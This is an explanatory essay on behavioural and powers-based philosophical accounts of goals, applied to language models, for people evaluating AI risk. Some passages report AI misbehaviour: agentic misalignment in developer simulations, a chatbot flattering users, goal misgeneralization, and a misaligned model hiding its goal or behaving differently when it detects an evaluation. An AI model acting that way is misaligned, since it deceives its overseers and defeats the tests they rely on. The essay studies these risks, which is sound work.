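# Behavioural and powers-based accounts of goals in AI systems

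## What it means to say that a language model has a goal

A goal claim is a statement that a system behaves as it does because of an outcome it aims at. "The falcon is circling to catch a vole" is a goal claim, and so is "the chatbot is flattering its user to keep the conversation going". Philosophers call the property of having such an aim goal-directedness, and many allow that it comes in degrees. They also apply the term well beyond creatures with minds. In *Teleology* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Tugby suggests that the thermostats and snake plants in his home are arguably goal-directed. Goal explanations account for what a system does now by an outcome that may come later, but they don't require the future to affect the present. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation must rest on something about the knife as it is today. Behavioural and powers-based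 accounts disagree about what that something is when the system is a language model.

### What people use goal claims for

One use of attributing a goal to a system is to explain what it has already done. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, ran simulations on models from six developers to find out how they misbehave, and sorted the failures into two broad kinds. In "harmful compliance" the model follows a harmful request. In "agentic misalignment" it pursues a motivation of its own. The harmful act could look the same in the logs in both cases, but what the model was trying to do affects the remedy, because screening users' requests does little about a motive that no user supplied.

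Knowing a system's goals also helps people predict what it will probably do in an untested situation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that our ability to predict complex agents depends on attributing goals to them. Whether this works for language models is an empirical question, and some of the most careful evidence concerns beliefs instead of goals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model for 16 different judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent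 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Attributing a mental state to a model can therefore help predict its behaviour. But many of the prompts told the model which errors or payoffs to care about, so the result reveals little about what a model would aim at without such instructions.

Claims about a model's goals matter most when they are used to judge risk. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A model with such a goal would pursue it flexibly across different situations and hide it when it could. The company cited experience with similar earlier models, simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and argued that the model could not have hidden such a goal from all of these. It concluded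 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but conceded that it knew of no way to fully rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in untested scenarios. In April, Anthropic made a similar claim about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

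### Weights, prompts and policies

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, typically billions of them, called weights. It takes in a text, the prompt, and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs score well on some measure. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the prompt changes. The prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that some of its outputs trigger actions and the results are added to the prompt as text.

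For questions about goals, a language model is usefully described by its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action *a* in situation *s*. The situation is whatever the prompt contains, and the action is a reply or a tool call. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and let it move up, down, left or right one step at a time. Its policy on a grid consists of four probabilities for each open square, which the researchers estimated by running the agent ten times per grid and counting its moves. Nobody could do this for a chatbot that accepts any text, so an evaluator sees only a small part of such a chatbot's policy.

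To compare a candidate goal with a policy, we need to state the goal just as exactly. The usual choice is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. "Get the coin" might become 1 for every run in which the agent picks up the coin and 0 for every other run, and intermediate numbers can express preferences among partial successes. This is close to a long-standing usage in philosophy. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of states or assignments of utility to them. Writing down a utility function states the hypothesis that a system has a certain goal, but does not show that the hypothesis is true.

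The training distribution is the range of situations a system met in training and how often it met each. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones it meets later. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes such shift as often inevitable, because the world contains things that a controlled training setting lacks, such as people who get in the way or parts that wear out. For a language model, a shift might be an unfamiliar tool, or a task that runs for days when training tasks took minutes. The term also applies to safety tests, because the model's later work may fall outside the situations they covered.

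Observers of animals face shifts too, but they start with a good idea of what an animal wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, and that an observer who knows the goal can infer the animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goal and the beliefs are uncertain, so a single action fits many combinations of the two. The problem is worse in conversation, because an observer can check a person's words against their actions, whereas a model that only talks can contradict itself without ever doing anything that would settle which statement to believe.

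### Two accounts of what makes a goal claim true

Both accounts use the idea of a disposition, a property that links a thing to a characteristic effect under certain conditions. Fragility is the disposition to break when struck, and solubility is the disposition to dissolve in a liquid. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing its effect, as a glass can be fragile even if it is never struck.

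On a behavioural account, a system's goals are determined by its actual or possible behaviour, or by how well a goal predicts that behaviour. On an older version, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome by different routes and compensates for disturbances. On a newer version, which philosophers call interpretationism and which owes much to Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts what it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models and state it as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that this requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that very simple creatures could meet the condition. Behavioural accounts appeal to evaluators because behaviour is what they can observe.

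On a powers-based account, a system's goals belong to a wider class of properties that philosophers call powers. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explores a view of this kind. A power in this sense is a disposition that is a real feature of a thing and is directed at an effect, whether or not the effect ever occurs. For example, a model could have a power to end every reply with a question. Writers on AI risk often use "power" differently, to mean control or influence, as when they worry that a model might "seek power".

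Behavioural and powers theorists disagree about which fact explains which. For a behavioural theorist who counts possible behaviour, a glass is fragile because it would break if struck. For a powers theorist, it would break if struck because it is fragile, and what it would do is only evidence of the fragility. The two will agree about most glasses, but they can disagree when something interferes with the test, such as a guardian who would harden the glass at the instant of the blow. A language model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation raises a similar worry. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether chatbots have desires by looking at internal representations and dispositions to act, and "dispositions" there can be read in either sense. Developers' own definitions can also rely less on observed behaviour. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report,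 which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a latent property of a computation, one that need not be observable. This is not a theory of powers, and it concerns single computations, whereas a power would belong to the whole system. But under this definition, a clean record does not by definition rule out misalignment.

### Five demands on a usable test

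*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on video-game levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end. The agent's goal may be to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Both goals require the same moves on every level it has seen, so an observer cannot tell which one it has from its behaviour in training, however much of it they record.

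A usable test of goals must therefore distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in training. Otherwise, attributing a goal is least useful for predictions and risk judgements, which usually concern situations that training did not cover. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and that someone can always describe the goal more finely. No test will separate all of these possible goals, but a usable one must separate those that would lead to different conduct in the situations an evaluator cares about.

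Anyone who attributes a goal to a system should say in advance what would refute the attribution. Otherwise, they can protect the claim with an "unless" clause. Tugby shows that if an obstacle is simply anything that would prevent the outcome, the claim becomes "the outcome would occur, unless something stops it", which is true of every outcome and every system. This is easy to do with language models, because they may answer inconsistently when the user or the wording of the prompt changes, and an observer can dismiss each answer that doesn't fit the goal as interference. The problem is hardest with hidden goals. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle decide that it must not risk discovery and so do nothing suspicious for many months, in which case good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. The company thinks this is very unlikely in current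 models because it would expect less careful models to have failed visibly along the way, a reason that can at least be checked.

A system can have a goal it never reaches, so a test for goals has to allow for failure. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is hunting, even if no mouse ever appears. A system may also lack the skill to reach its goal. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the agent chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and more crowded with walls, but it would be rash to conclude that its goal had weakened. Allowing for failure also matters for safety, because the goals that evaluators most want to detect are ones they hope no model will ever achieve, and a test that required success would detect them too late.

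The opposite error is to attribute goals to everything. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse wandering at random in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, since none leads to any, so a naive test that checks only whether the mouse follows a best strategy will count it as seeking cheese. A stone lying still passes the same test. Powers-based accounts run a similar risk, because salt has a power to dissolve, and Tugby notes that with a low enough threshold most or even all powers would count as goal-directed. Some philosophers accept that result, but it is useless to an evaluator, because a property that everything has cannot distinguish the systems to worry about. Another reason for strictness is that fluent, responsive language invites people to see intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such attributions can arise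 from the observer's habits of interpretation instead of from any capacity of the system.

Finally, an evaluator must be able to run the test with the access they have. An outsider may have only a chat window. Someone with the weights can also examine the model's internal states, and the developer can also consult the training records and monitor the model in use. Even extensive access has limits. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design environments at will and the agent sees its whole environment, always acts to maximise its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An account of goals could be correct but unusable if applying it required knowing how a model would respond to every possible prompt.

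## Defining goals by patterns of behaviour

System-property theorists hold that a system has a goal when its behaviour follows a certain pattern, one that an observer can describe without using "goal" or similar terms. Some writers call this view the cybernetic theory because it began with machines. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked during the Second World War on a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they later asked whether one analysis of purpose could cover both machines and animals.

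### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study an object through its output (the changes it makes in its surroundings) and its input (the outside events that change it), deliberately leaving out its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague and used examples to show that it marked a real difference. They counted a torpedo that seeks its target as purposeful in itself, but not a clock or a gun. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement leads to no particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random.

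To make the idea more precise, they turned to negative feedback. A system with negative feedback responds to the gap between its present state and a target state by shrinking it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heating then affects the next reading. Such devices are ancient. *The Things We Do* describes a water clock by Ktesibios that kept the water in its vessel at a constant level, much as a toilet cistern does. Positive feedback adds to a signal without correcting anything, as when an amplifier takes in some of its own output. Some purposeful acts also involve no correction while they are under way. A frog snaps at a fly too fast for any signal from the fly to reach its muscles in time.

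Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought teleology had lost credibility mainly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one, and that when people rejected that idea, they also gave up the useful concept of purpose.

### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers who developed the theory wanted a definition that didn't depend on one kind of mechanism. R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel each produced a version in the 1950s and early 1960s, and most versions rest on two notions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome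 if the system didn't compensate. The biologist E. S. Russell expressed a similar idea in one of the rules that appear in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it".

These definitions are meant to replace purposive language with descriptions that any physicist could accept. Take the claim that a falcon is flying in order to catch a vole. In the theorists' terms, the falcon reaches the vole from wherever in the field it starts, and if the vole bolts or a tree stands in the way, the falcon's flight changes and it still reaches the vole. Likewise, with the thermostat, the room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 17, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Neither description mentions wanting, trying or being for the sake of anything. The definitions also exclude some behaviour that looks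 purposeful. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used the knee-jerk reflex to argue that a process can follow a built-in program and still have no goal, because the reflex lacks persistence.

Nagel also stated the idea formally, as Tugby sets out. Let *S* be a system, *G* a state it can be in, and *A*, *B* and *C* the parts whose condition affects whether *S* is in *G*. The condition of the system at a given moment is (*A*ₓ, *B*ᵧ, *C*_z), where each subscript gives the condition of one part. Nagel called a change in one part a primary variation if it would take *S* out of *G* when everything else stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that *S* later returns to *G* or is heading back towards it. His example was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about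 90 per cent. Extra water released into the blood by the muscles would raise this percentage on its own, but the kidneys respond by removing more water. A further variable for the environment covers outside disturbances, such as the animal taking a drink.

On Nagel's account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, because systems can compensate for a wider or narrower range of primary variations. He could also explain why biologists still talk about goals when they could in principle stop. He thought goal explanations emphasise the end of a process, mechanical explanations emphasise the conditions that start it, and the two differ in little else. If he is right, anyone can test a claim about a system's goal without examining its internal workings, by putting the system in different situations, obstructing it in different ways and seeing whether it keeps reaching the same outcome.

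### Why the theory ignores origins

System-property theorists hold that a system's goal depends only on how the system is organised. They accept that selection and design usually explain how it came to be organised that way. Many philosophers of biology instead explain goals by history. On their view, the heart's goal is to beat because natural selection preserved hearts that beat. The same approach would naturally take a machine's goals from its designers' intentions. For system-property theorists, a system that came together by accident could have the same goal as one that an engineer built.

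They have two reasons for leaving designers out. One is that a machine's behaviour can depart from what its maker intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might turn out to pursue innocent people against its designer's wishes, and it would be odd to say that its goal was still the one in the plans. The other is that the theory is meant to be reductive. As Tugby observes, an intention is itself aimed at an outcome, so defining a machine's goal by its designer's intentions would only explain one kind of goal by another. The theory therefore allows that an agent trained to fetch a coin may actually have the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level.

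### Marbles and pendulums

The theory's defenders worried most about systems that meet its criteria too easily. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed. It is therefore both plastic and persistent with respect to lying at the bottom, as a pendulum is with respect to hanging straight down. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

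Nagel therefore added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps an engine's speed steady by controlling how much steam enters it. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the engine's construction links them. With the marble, by contrast, the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that returns it.

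Bedau considers several readings of this condition and finds that each fails. A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has two independent variables, and a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two independent restoring forces, but neither pendulum has a goal. If the condition instead requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent of each other, it also excludes the kidneys, because a working goal-directed system is built to balance those forces. Nagel's last version allows for this by discounting any balance that the system itself brings about, as the governor does. But a marble's bowl brings about a balance in the same sense, because if the bowl were smashed, nothing would return the marble to where it was.

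A theorist has two other replies. One is to insist on negative feedback, which excludes the marble because it has nothing resembling a sensor. The other is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very small degree, since it compensates for nudges inside the bowl but does not return if someone lifts it onto the table. Tugby leaves the choice to readers, and doubts that much follows from cases that depend on intuitions about what the word "goal" covers. Nagel allowed that the boundary might move as knowledge grows, since physicists before Newton had thought that even falling bodies were goal-directed. An evaluator can accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees, provided that nobody treats a tiny degree as grounds for alarm. Behavioural definitions have more difficulty with systems that fail to reach their goals.

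### The problem of failure

The philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories. They allow us to attribute a goal to a kind of system once we have seen such systems reach an outcome by various routes and despite disturbances. But much goal-directed behaviour never succeeds. A homing missile may miss because its target releases decoys. Scientists may search for a chemical element that does not exist, so there are no alternative routes to it and no signals from it to correct the search.

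In the founding paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine designed to collide with a moving light. If it overshoots badly when the light moves, it receives a stronger signal to turn the other way, and its swings widen until it misses the light. They compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When the patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand swings further and further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The machine and the patient both have goals they fail to reach, so a definition that required success would exclude them.

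An account of goals can drop the requirement of success and count a system as goal-directed if its behaviour looks like the early part of a successful attempt. Israel Scheffler objected in 1963 that the same behaviour can fit several goals. We would say that a cat crouching at a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, even if nothing emerges, but the crouching fits other goals equally well, such as catching a bird. Tugby describes a similar case in which his baby son cried at night and nobody woke up. The boy may have wanted milk, or to play, or to be cuddled, and the crying alone does not show which.

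On the system-property theory, the cat's behaviour is what makes a claim about its goal true. If the behaviour fits several goals equally well, nothing makes one of them the cat's real goal. The theorist therefore can't say that the crouching is just weak evidence of a goal we don't know, as someone could who thinks the goal is a fact about the cat's mind. Nor can the theorist appeal to what the cat intends, for the same reason that appealing to designers' intentions didn't help.

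Some theorists, including Fred Adams in 1979, proposed that an internal representation of the outcome determines a system's goal. In a thermostat, for instance, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature even if the room never reaches it. Tugby doubts that anything so simple can literally represent a temperature to itself. His doubt has less force for complex computers, but it is serious for a theory meant to cover thermostats and kidneys as well.

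### Asking what would have happened

Scheffler's cat caught nothing, but it would have pounced if a mouse had come out. A statement like this, about what would happen in circumstances that are not actual, is called a counterfactual. Andrew Woodfield noted in 1976 that counterfactuals were the most obvious way to save the theory, and Nagel himself sometimes wrote as if he relied on them: had there been more water in the blood, the kidneys would have adjusted. Following Tugby, we can state the proposal for the cat as a biconditional, a claim that two statements are true in exactly the same cases:

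> The goal of the cat's crouching is to catch a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it by persistent means.

The last three words keep what was good in the older definition. If the mouse ran, the cat would chase it. The part after "if and only if" contains no word for a goal, so the reduction still looks possible. The cat can also now have a goal it never reaches.

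Philosophers have tried the same approach with dispositions, and it ran into problems there too. On the simplest version, a thing has a disposition to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in that way were it to undergo the stimulus. In 1994, C. B. Martin published an objection involving a live electric wire. Suppose that a wire is live if and only if current would flow into a conductor that touched it. Now connect the wire to a machine that cuts the power at the instant of contact. No current would flow, so the analysis implies that the wire is not live, even though it is live until something touches it. Martin called the machine an electro-fink, and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes or adds a disposition at the moment someone tests it. If a fink switched the power on at contact, the analysis would count a dead wire as live.

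The cat's goal can be finked too. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat much prefers. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and never catch it, so the biconditional implies that it was not crouching to catch a mouse, although by hypothesis it was. Nissen had used similar examples against Nagel in 1981, well before Martin's paper. Someone may be trying to unlock a door although they would give up if the lock looked intimidating, or trying to lift a weight although they would pull a muscle as soon as they began.

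*Minkish dispositions* argues more narrowly that finks refute the counterfactual as an analysis of the ordinary claim that the wire is live, but not as an analysis of the philosophers' formula "disposed to conduct when touched". This does little to help system-property theorists, who wanted to explain ordinary claims about what falcons and cats are doing.

An obvious patch is to add that the cat's goal must not change in the meantime. But that puts the word "goal" back into the definition of a goal. David Lewis found a better one for dispositions in 1997. He noticed that finks generally work by altering something in the thing itself, namely the internal state that makes it behave as the disposition requires. This state is the disposition's causal base. Lewis's repair is to ask what would happen if the thing kept its causal base for long enough to respond. Applied to the cat, it gives:

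> The cat's crouching at time *t* has catching a mouse as its goal if and only if the following is true: if a mouse came out at *t* and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties until a later time *t*′, the cat would catch it by persistent means.

The salmon no longer matters, because a cat that has turned its attention to fish has lost some of those properties. But the theorist must now specify which properties the cat has to keep, and calling them "the ones that make it want the mouse" would make the definition circular again. The repair also gives up part of the original programme, in which Rosenblueth and colleagues set internal structure aside. An observer now needs to know whether an internal state has lasted through the test, and someone who can only chat with an AI system usually cannot find that out.

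### Masks and mimics

Lewis's repair deals only with interference that changes the thing itself. Alexander Bird replied in 1998 with the example of a nuclear reactor. A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction once it passes a critical mass. Engineers prevent the reaction by inserting boron rods, which absorb the radiation. The rods do not change the uranium's own properties, so the causal base remains, but no chain reaction occurs. Lewis's analysis therefore implies that the uranium lacks a disposition it plainly has. Bird called this kind of interference an antidote, and others call it a mask.

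A mimic causes the opposite error. Lewis himself described a styrofoam dish that makes an annoying noise when struck. A man nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart if he heard it. So the dish would break if someone struck it, although it is not fragile. Requiring the dish to keep its own properties makes no difference, since it keeps them until the man gets hold of it.

An example from the older debate about goals, Douglas Ehring's 1984 case of a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark and wounds its victims without killing them, can illustrate both problems. Tugby suggests that strange shadows cast by the prey might disorientate the bird. The shadows would then mask its goal of killing, since they leave the bird unchanged. In a version without the shadows, the bird is a mimic. It persistently acts in ways that end in a wound, so the counterfactual test identifies wounding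 as its goal, although by hypothesis it is trying to kill.

A similar difficulty arises with Scheffler's cat, even if nobody interferes with the cat. If a bowl of cream appeared within reach, the cat would go after it too, so by the test, its crouching at the mousehole is directed at getting cream.

These examples are not equally strong. With the wire, the uranium and the dish, we can check the intended verdict independently, by removing the machine or the rods, or by striking the dish when the man is out. With Ehring's bird, the aim to kill is only stipulated, and a determined behaviourist could answer that a bird that would merely wound in every possible situation aims to wound. The cream example is harder to dismiss because it requires only an ordinary cat with more than one appetite. A theorist might add that the crouching must improve the cat's chances of success, which it does for mice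 and not for cream. But crouching would also improve the cat's chances of catching anything else that lives in the hole.

### Ruling out obstacles

It seems natural to answer all the cases of interference by saying that the test was unfair. Woodfield, who was not a system-property theorist, considered how Braithwaite might build this answer into his definition. He suggested the condition that the behaviour would have led to the outcome if no obstacles had been present and nothing essential had been missing. However, it is hard to say what counts as an obstacle.

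We could try to list the obstacles. The cat would catch the mouse if nobody offered it salmon, no dog came in, no pane of glass covered the hole, the cat did not have a bad paw, and so on. There will always be another way for the hunt to go wrong, so nobody could finish the definition. We could instead describe obstacles in general, most naturally as whatever would prevent the cat from catching the mouse. But that turns the definition into the kind of "unless" clause that any system, even a teapot, satisfies.

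A theorist could try to avoid both problems by appealing to "ideal" or "ordinary" conditions, but this would make the definition circular, because we can decide which conditions are ideal only if we already know the animal's goal. Tugby tests the proposal with another of Scheffler's animals, a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. Suppose it is freezing outside, so that if the door opened the dog would feel the cold on its nose and stay in. To defend the claim that the dog was trying to get out, the theorist has to say that the weather is not ideal. But that assumes the dog's goal is to leave, since cold weather is perfectly suitable for staying in a cave.

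### Counting cases

The best defence of a reduction gives up the search for a single test. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) argue that no single counterfactual can capture a disposition, even one tailored to avoid finks and masks. Other philosophers had tried to make the test more specific, for example by saying that a thing is fragile if it would break when dropped from exactly one metre, onto a surface of a certain hardness, through air of a certain density. But a concrete block that isn't fragile might have a single weak spot, so that this exact drop would shatter it. A fragile crystal glass might survive the same drop because of the way it happened to land. Manley and Wasserman also point out that one glass can be more fragile than another, whereas a counterfactual is simply true or false.

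Their own analysis counts cases. Put in general terms, it says:

> A thing is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if and only if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of the *C*-cases.

A *C*-case is one specific way the circumstances can arise, such as a particular kind of drop. The block breaks in very few of these cases, and the glass breaks in most.

Applied to goals, the proposal is that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if the cat would catch one in a suitable proportion of the ways a mouse might appear. This avoids having to list obstacles such as salmon or a dog, because far more of the possible cases have neither. The proposal also fits the theory's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and it resembles how people actually judge goals, by looking at how something behaves over a range of situations. It doesn't solve the problem of the cream, however.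 The cat would get the cream in a large proportion of the cases in which cream appeared, so its crouching would equally count as directed at getting cream. The proposal copes well with interference only when it is rare among the possible cases, not when it happens in nearly all of them.

Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the central idea that dispositions are a matter of proportion, but finds two faults in the analysis, one of which concerns chance. An object might have a 99 per cent chance of breaking in each kind of drop. On the standard account of counterfactuals, it *would* break in a given kind of drop only if it breaks in all the most similar possible situations in which that drop occurs. Because it has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, this is not so for any kind of drop, and the analysis implies that the object isn't fragile. Vetter's remedy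 is to make the cases so specific that each is a single complete course of events, in which the object either breaks or does not. Applying the analysis to language models requires some such remedy, since the software usually picks each token by chance, and a model that gives the same answer 99 times in 100 is just like her object.

Vetter also objects to the word "suitable". If fragility is a disposition to break when dropped, a fragile thing might break in 70 per cent of the relevant cases. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred needs to become violent on only about a third of evenings to count as disposed to become violent in the evening. Some dispositions have no particular trigger. If fragility is a disposition to break, the cases include every situation in which a glass stands safely in a cupboard, and the proportion may fall below 1 per cent. A suitable proportion can therefore lie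 almost anywhere between none and all, so the word has very little content. Vetter asks what the proportion has to be suitable for. The first answer she considers is that it must make the claim about the disposition true when it should be, but that would make the analysis as empty as a proviso excluding whatever prevents the outcome.

Vetter would prefer a uniformly low proportion, measured over all possible situations. That may work for fragility, but goals need a stricter standard, because a cat ends up in many conditions, each in a small share of possible situations, and few of those conditions are its goals.

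Her objection weakens the analysis more as a definition than as a guide to testing. An evaluator can choose a set of situations and a threshold before the test begins. For example, they might predict that a model with a certain goal will act on it in at least 80 of 100 scenarios, and anyone can then check whether it does. But the analysis cannot explain why 80 is the right number or why those are the right scenarios, so the evaluator has to rely on an understanding of the goal that they already have.

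### How much the counterexamples prove

Tugby's argument against counterfactual analyses is closer to an induction than a proof. Philosophers have been revising the analysis of dispositions since the 1990s, each revision has met with new counterexamples, and attempts to define goals have so far failed in the same ways. He thinks this is reason enough to try something else. But each counterexample refutes only one formulation, and he says he cannot rule out a reductive solution.

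Even a definition without counterexamples would leave Nagel with the question of what makes the counterfactuals true. Suppose that the dog would leave the cave if the door opened. Those who treat goals as real powers say that this is true because the dog wants to get out. If they are right, the goal explains the counterfactual, and the system-property theory reverses the order of explanation. Nagel would need an explanation that mentions only mechanisms. For a thermostat, the explanation is that its metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. Nobody can yet give a full explanation of this kind for a dog, so both sides can still expect the complete explanation to support their view.

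Plasticity and persistence could still be evidence of goals even if goals cannot be reduced to patterns of behaviour. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* builds on Braithwaite's notion of plasticity to define goal-directedness in a way that Kodaj expects mainstream physicalists to reject. One can therefore look for goals as Nagel recommended, by obstructing a system and watching what it does, while denying that having a goal is only a matter of behaviour.

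## Defining goals as powers

Realists about powers answer the question Nagel left open. They hold that the dog would leave the cave if the door opened because of a property the dog has now and would still have if the door never opened. Tugby treats such counterfactuals as symptoms of a disposition, which can be present even when those counterfactuals are false, as in the case of Martin's live wire.

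### Powers and laws of nature

The main rival to this view is categoricalism, which holds that a thing's properties determine what it is like but not what it will do. According to categoricalists, massive bodies attract one another only because there is a law of gravitation, and in a world with different laws, bodies could have the same property of mass but behave differently. Powers theorists think this is impossible, because they take a tendency to attract other bodies and to resist acceleration to be part of what mass is. They also find categorical properties obscure. As Tugby explains, we learn about the world by interacting with it, so it is hard to see how we could know anything about a property that is wholly distinct from its effects.

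Kroll (2017) offers another argument for realism in *Teleological Dispositions*. Suppose Manley and Wasserman are right, and a particle with a certain charge would respond in a certain way in a suitable proportion of cases. Charge may be a fundamental property, with no underlying structure. If the charge is just this fact about proportions, nothing explains the fact, and we have to give up the plausible principle that what a thing would do depends on how it is. We can keep the principle if the charge is a state of the particle. The argument is weaker for language models, because their dispositions depend on their weights. A behavioural theorist can explain what a model would do by citing the weights and the arithmetic performed on them, without adding a power.

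Alexander Bird (2025), in his review of Tugby's book *Teleology*, makes a similar point about goals in general. An opponent can replace each power Tugby describes with an ordinary property and a law of nature, which together explain everything in the actual world that the power explains. The two views differ only about other possible worlds, and Bird finds nothing in Tugby's treatment of goals that depends on those worlds. He also asks whether a law connecting one property to another would be directed at an effect in the same sense as a power is.

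Bird raises a strong objection to the claim that goals are irreducible features of the world, and experiments on AI systems are unlikely to settle the dispute. But the opponent he imagines accepts the rest of Tugby's theory, including the idea that a goal is a present state of a system, even if that state never shows in its behaviour. An evaluator can use that idea without deciding whether the state is a power or an ordinary property governed by laws.

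### Goals as plastic and persistent powers

Tugby keeps the system-property theorists' two criteria but applies them to powers instead of behaviour. His proposal is roughly this:

> A system has an outcome as its goal if it has a power to bring about that outcome from different starting points, by different routes and despite disturbances.

On this view every power is directed at an end, but only some are directed at goals. An electron's charge is directed at attracting and repelling other particles, but this is not a goal, because the electron cannot find another way to do so when something intervenes. A homing missile has a goal because it changes course when its target does. It has this goal even while it sits in its holding bay, and a thermostat has one even if nobody ever switches it on. Tugby calls such goals latent, and says that they become active when the system starts to pursue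 them.

A more difficult case is a kind doctor who has the strength and knowledge to murder her patients, since it would be odd to say that murder is one of her goals. Tugby's answer is that she has an immediate power to heal but only an "iterated" power to murder, meaning a power to acquire that power, because her character would first have to change radically. This gives the right result, but it treats her kindness as part of the reason she has one power and lacks the other. A reductive theorist could not use her motives to identify her goals in this way. Tugby can, because he isn't trying to define goals in other terms, but his theory is then little help to someone who doesn't yet know the doctor's motives.

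Failure is easier to accommodate, because a system whose goal-directed power is activated either reaches the goal at once or begins a process that leads there unless interrupted. Ehring's bird of prey can therefore have a power to kill even if it only ever wounds, provided that it has the right anatomy and psychology. Tugby allows that the interference may come from another feature of the bird itself.

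The theory also implies that Scheffler's cat has a definite goal, which is whatever the power behind its crouching is directed at, even if nothing in its behaviour reveals it. However, a healthy cat has flexible powers to catch mice, catch birds and find cream, and it has all of them while it crouches. To say which one it is exercising, we need a further fact about the cat, such as what made it crouch or what it expects to come out of the hole. The theory gives us a reason to think such a fact exists, but no method for finding it.

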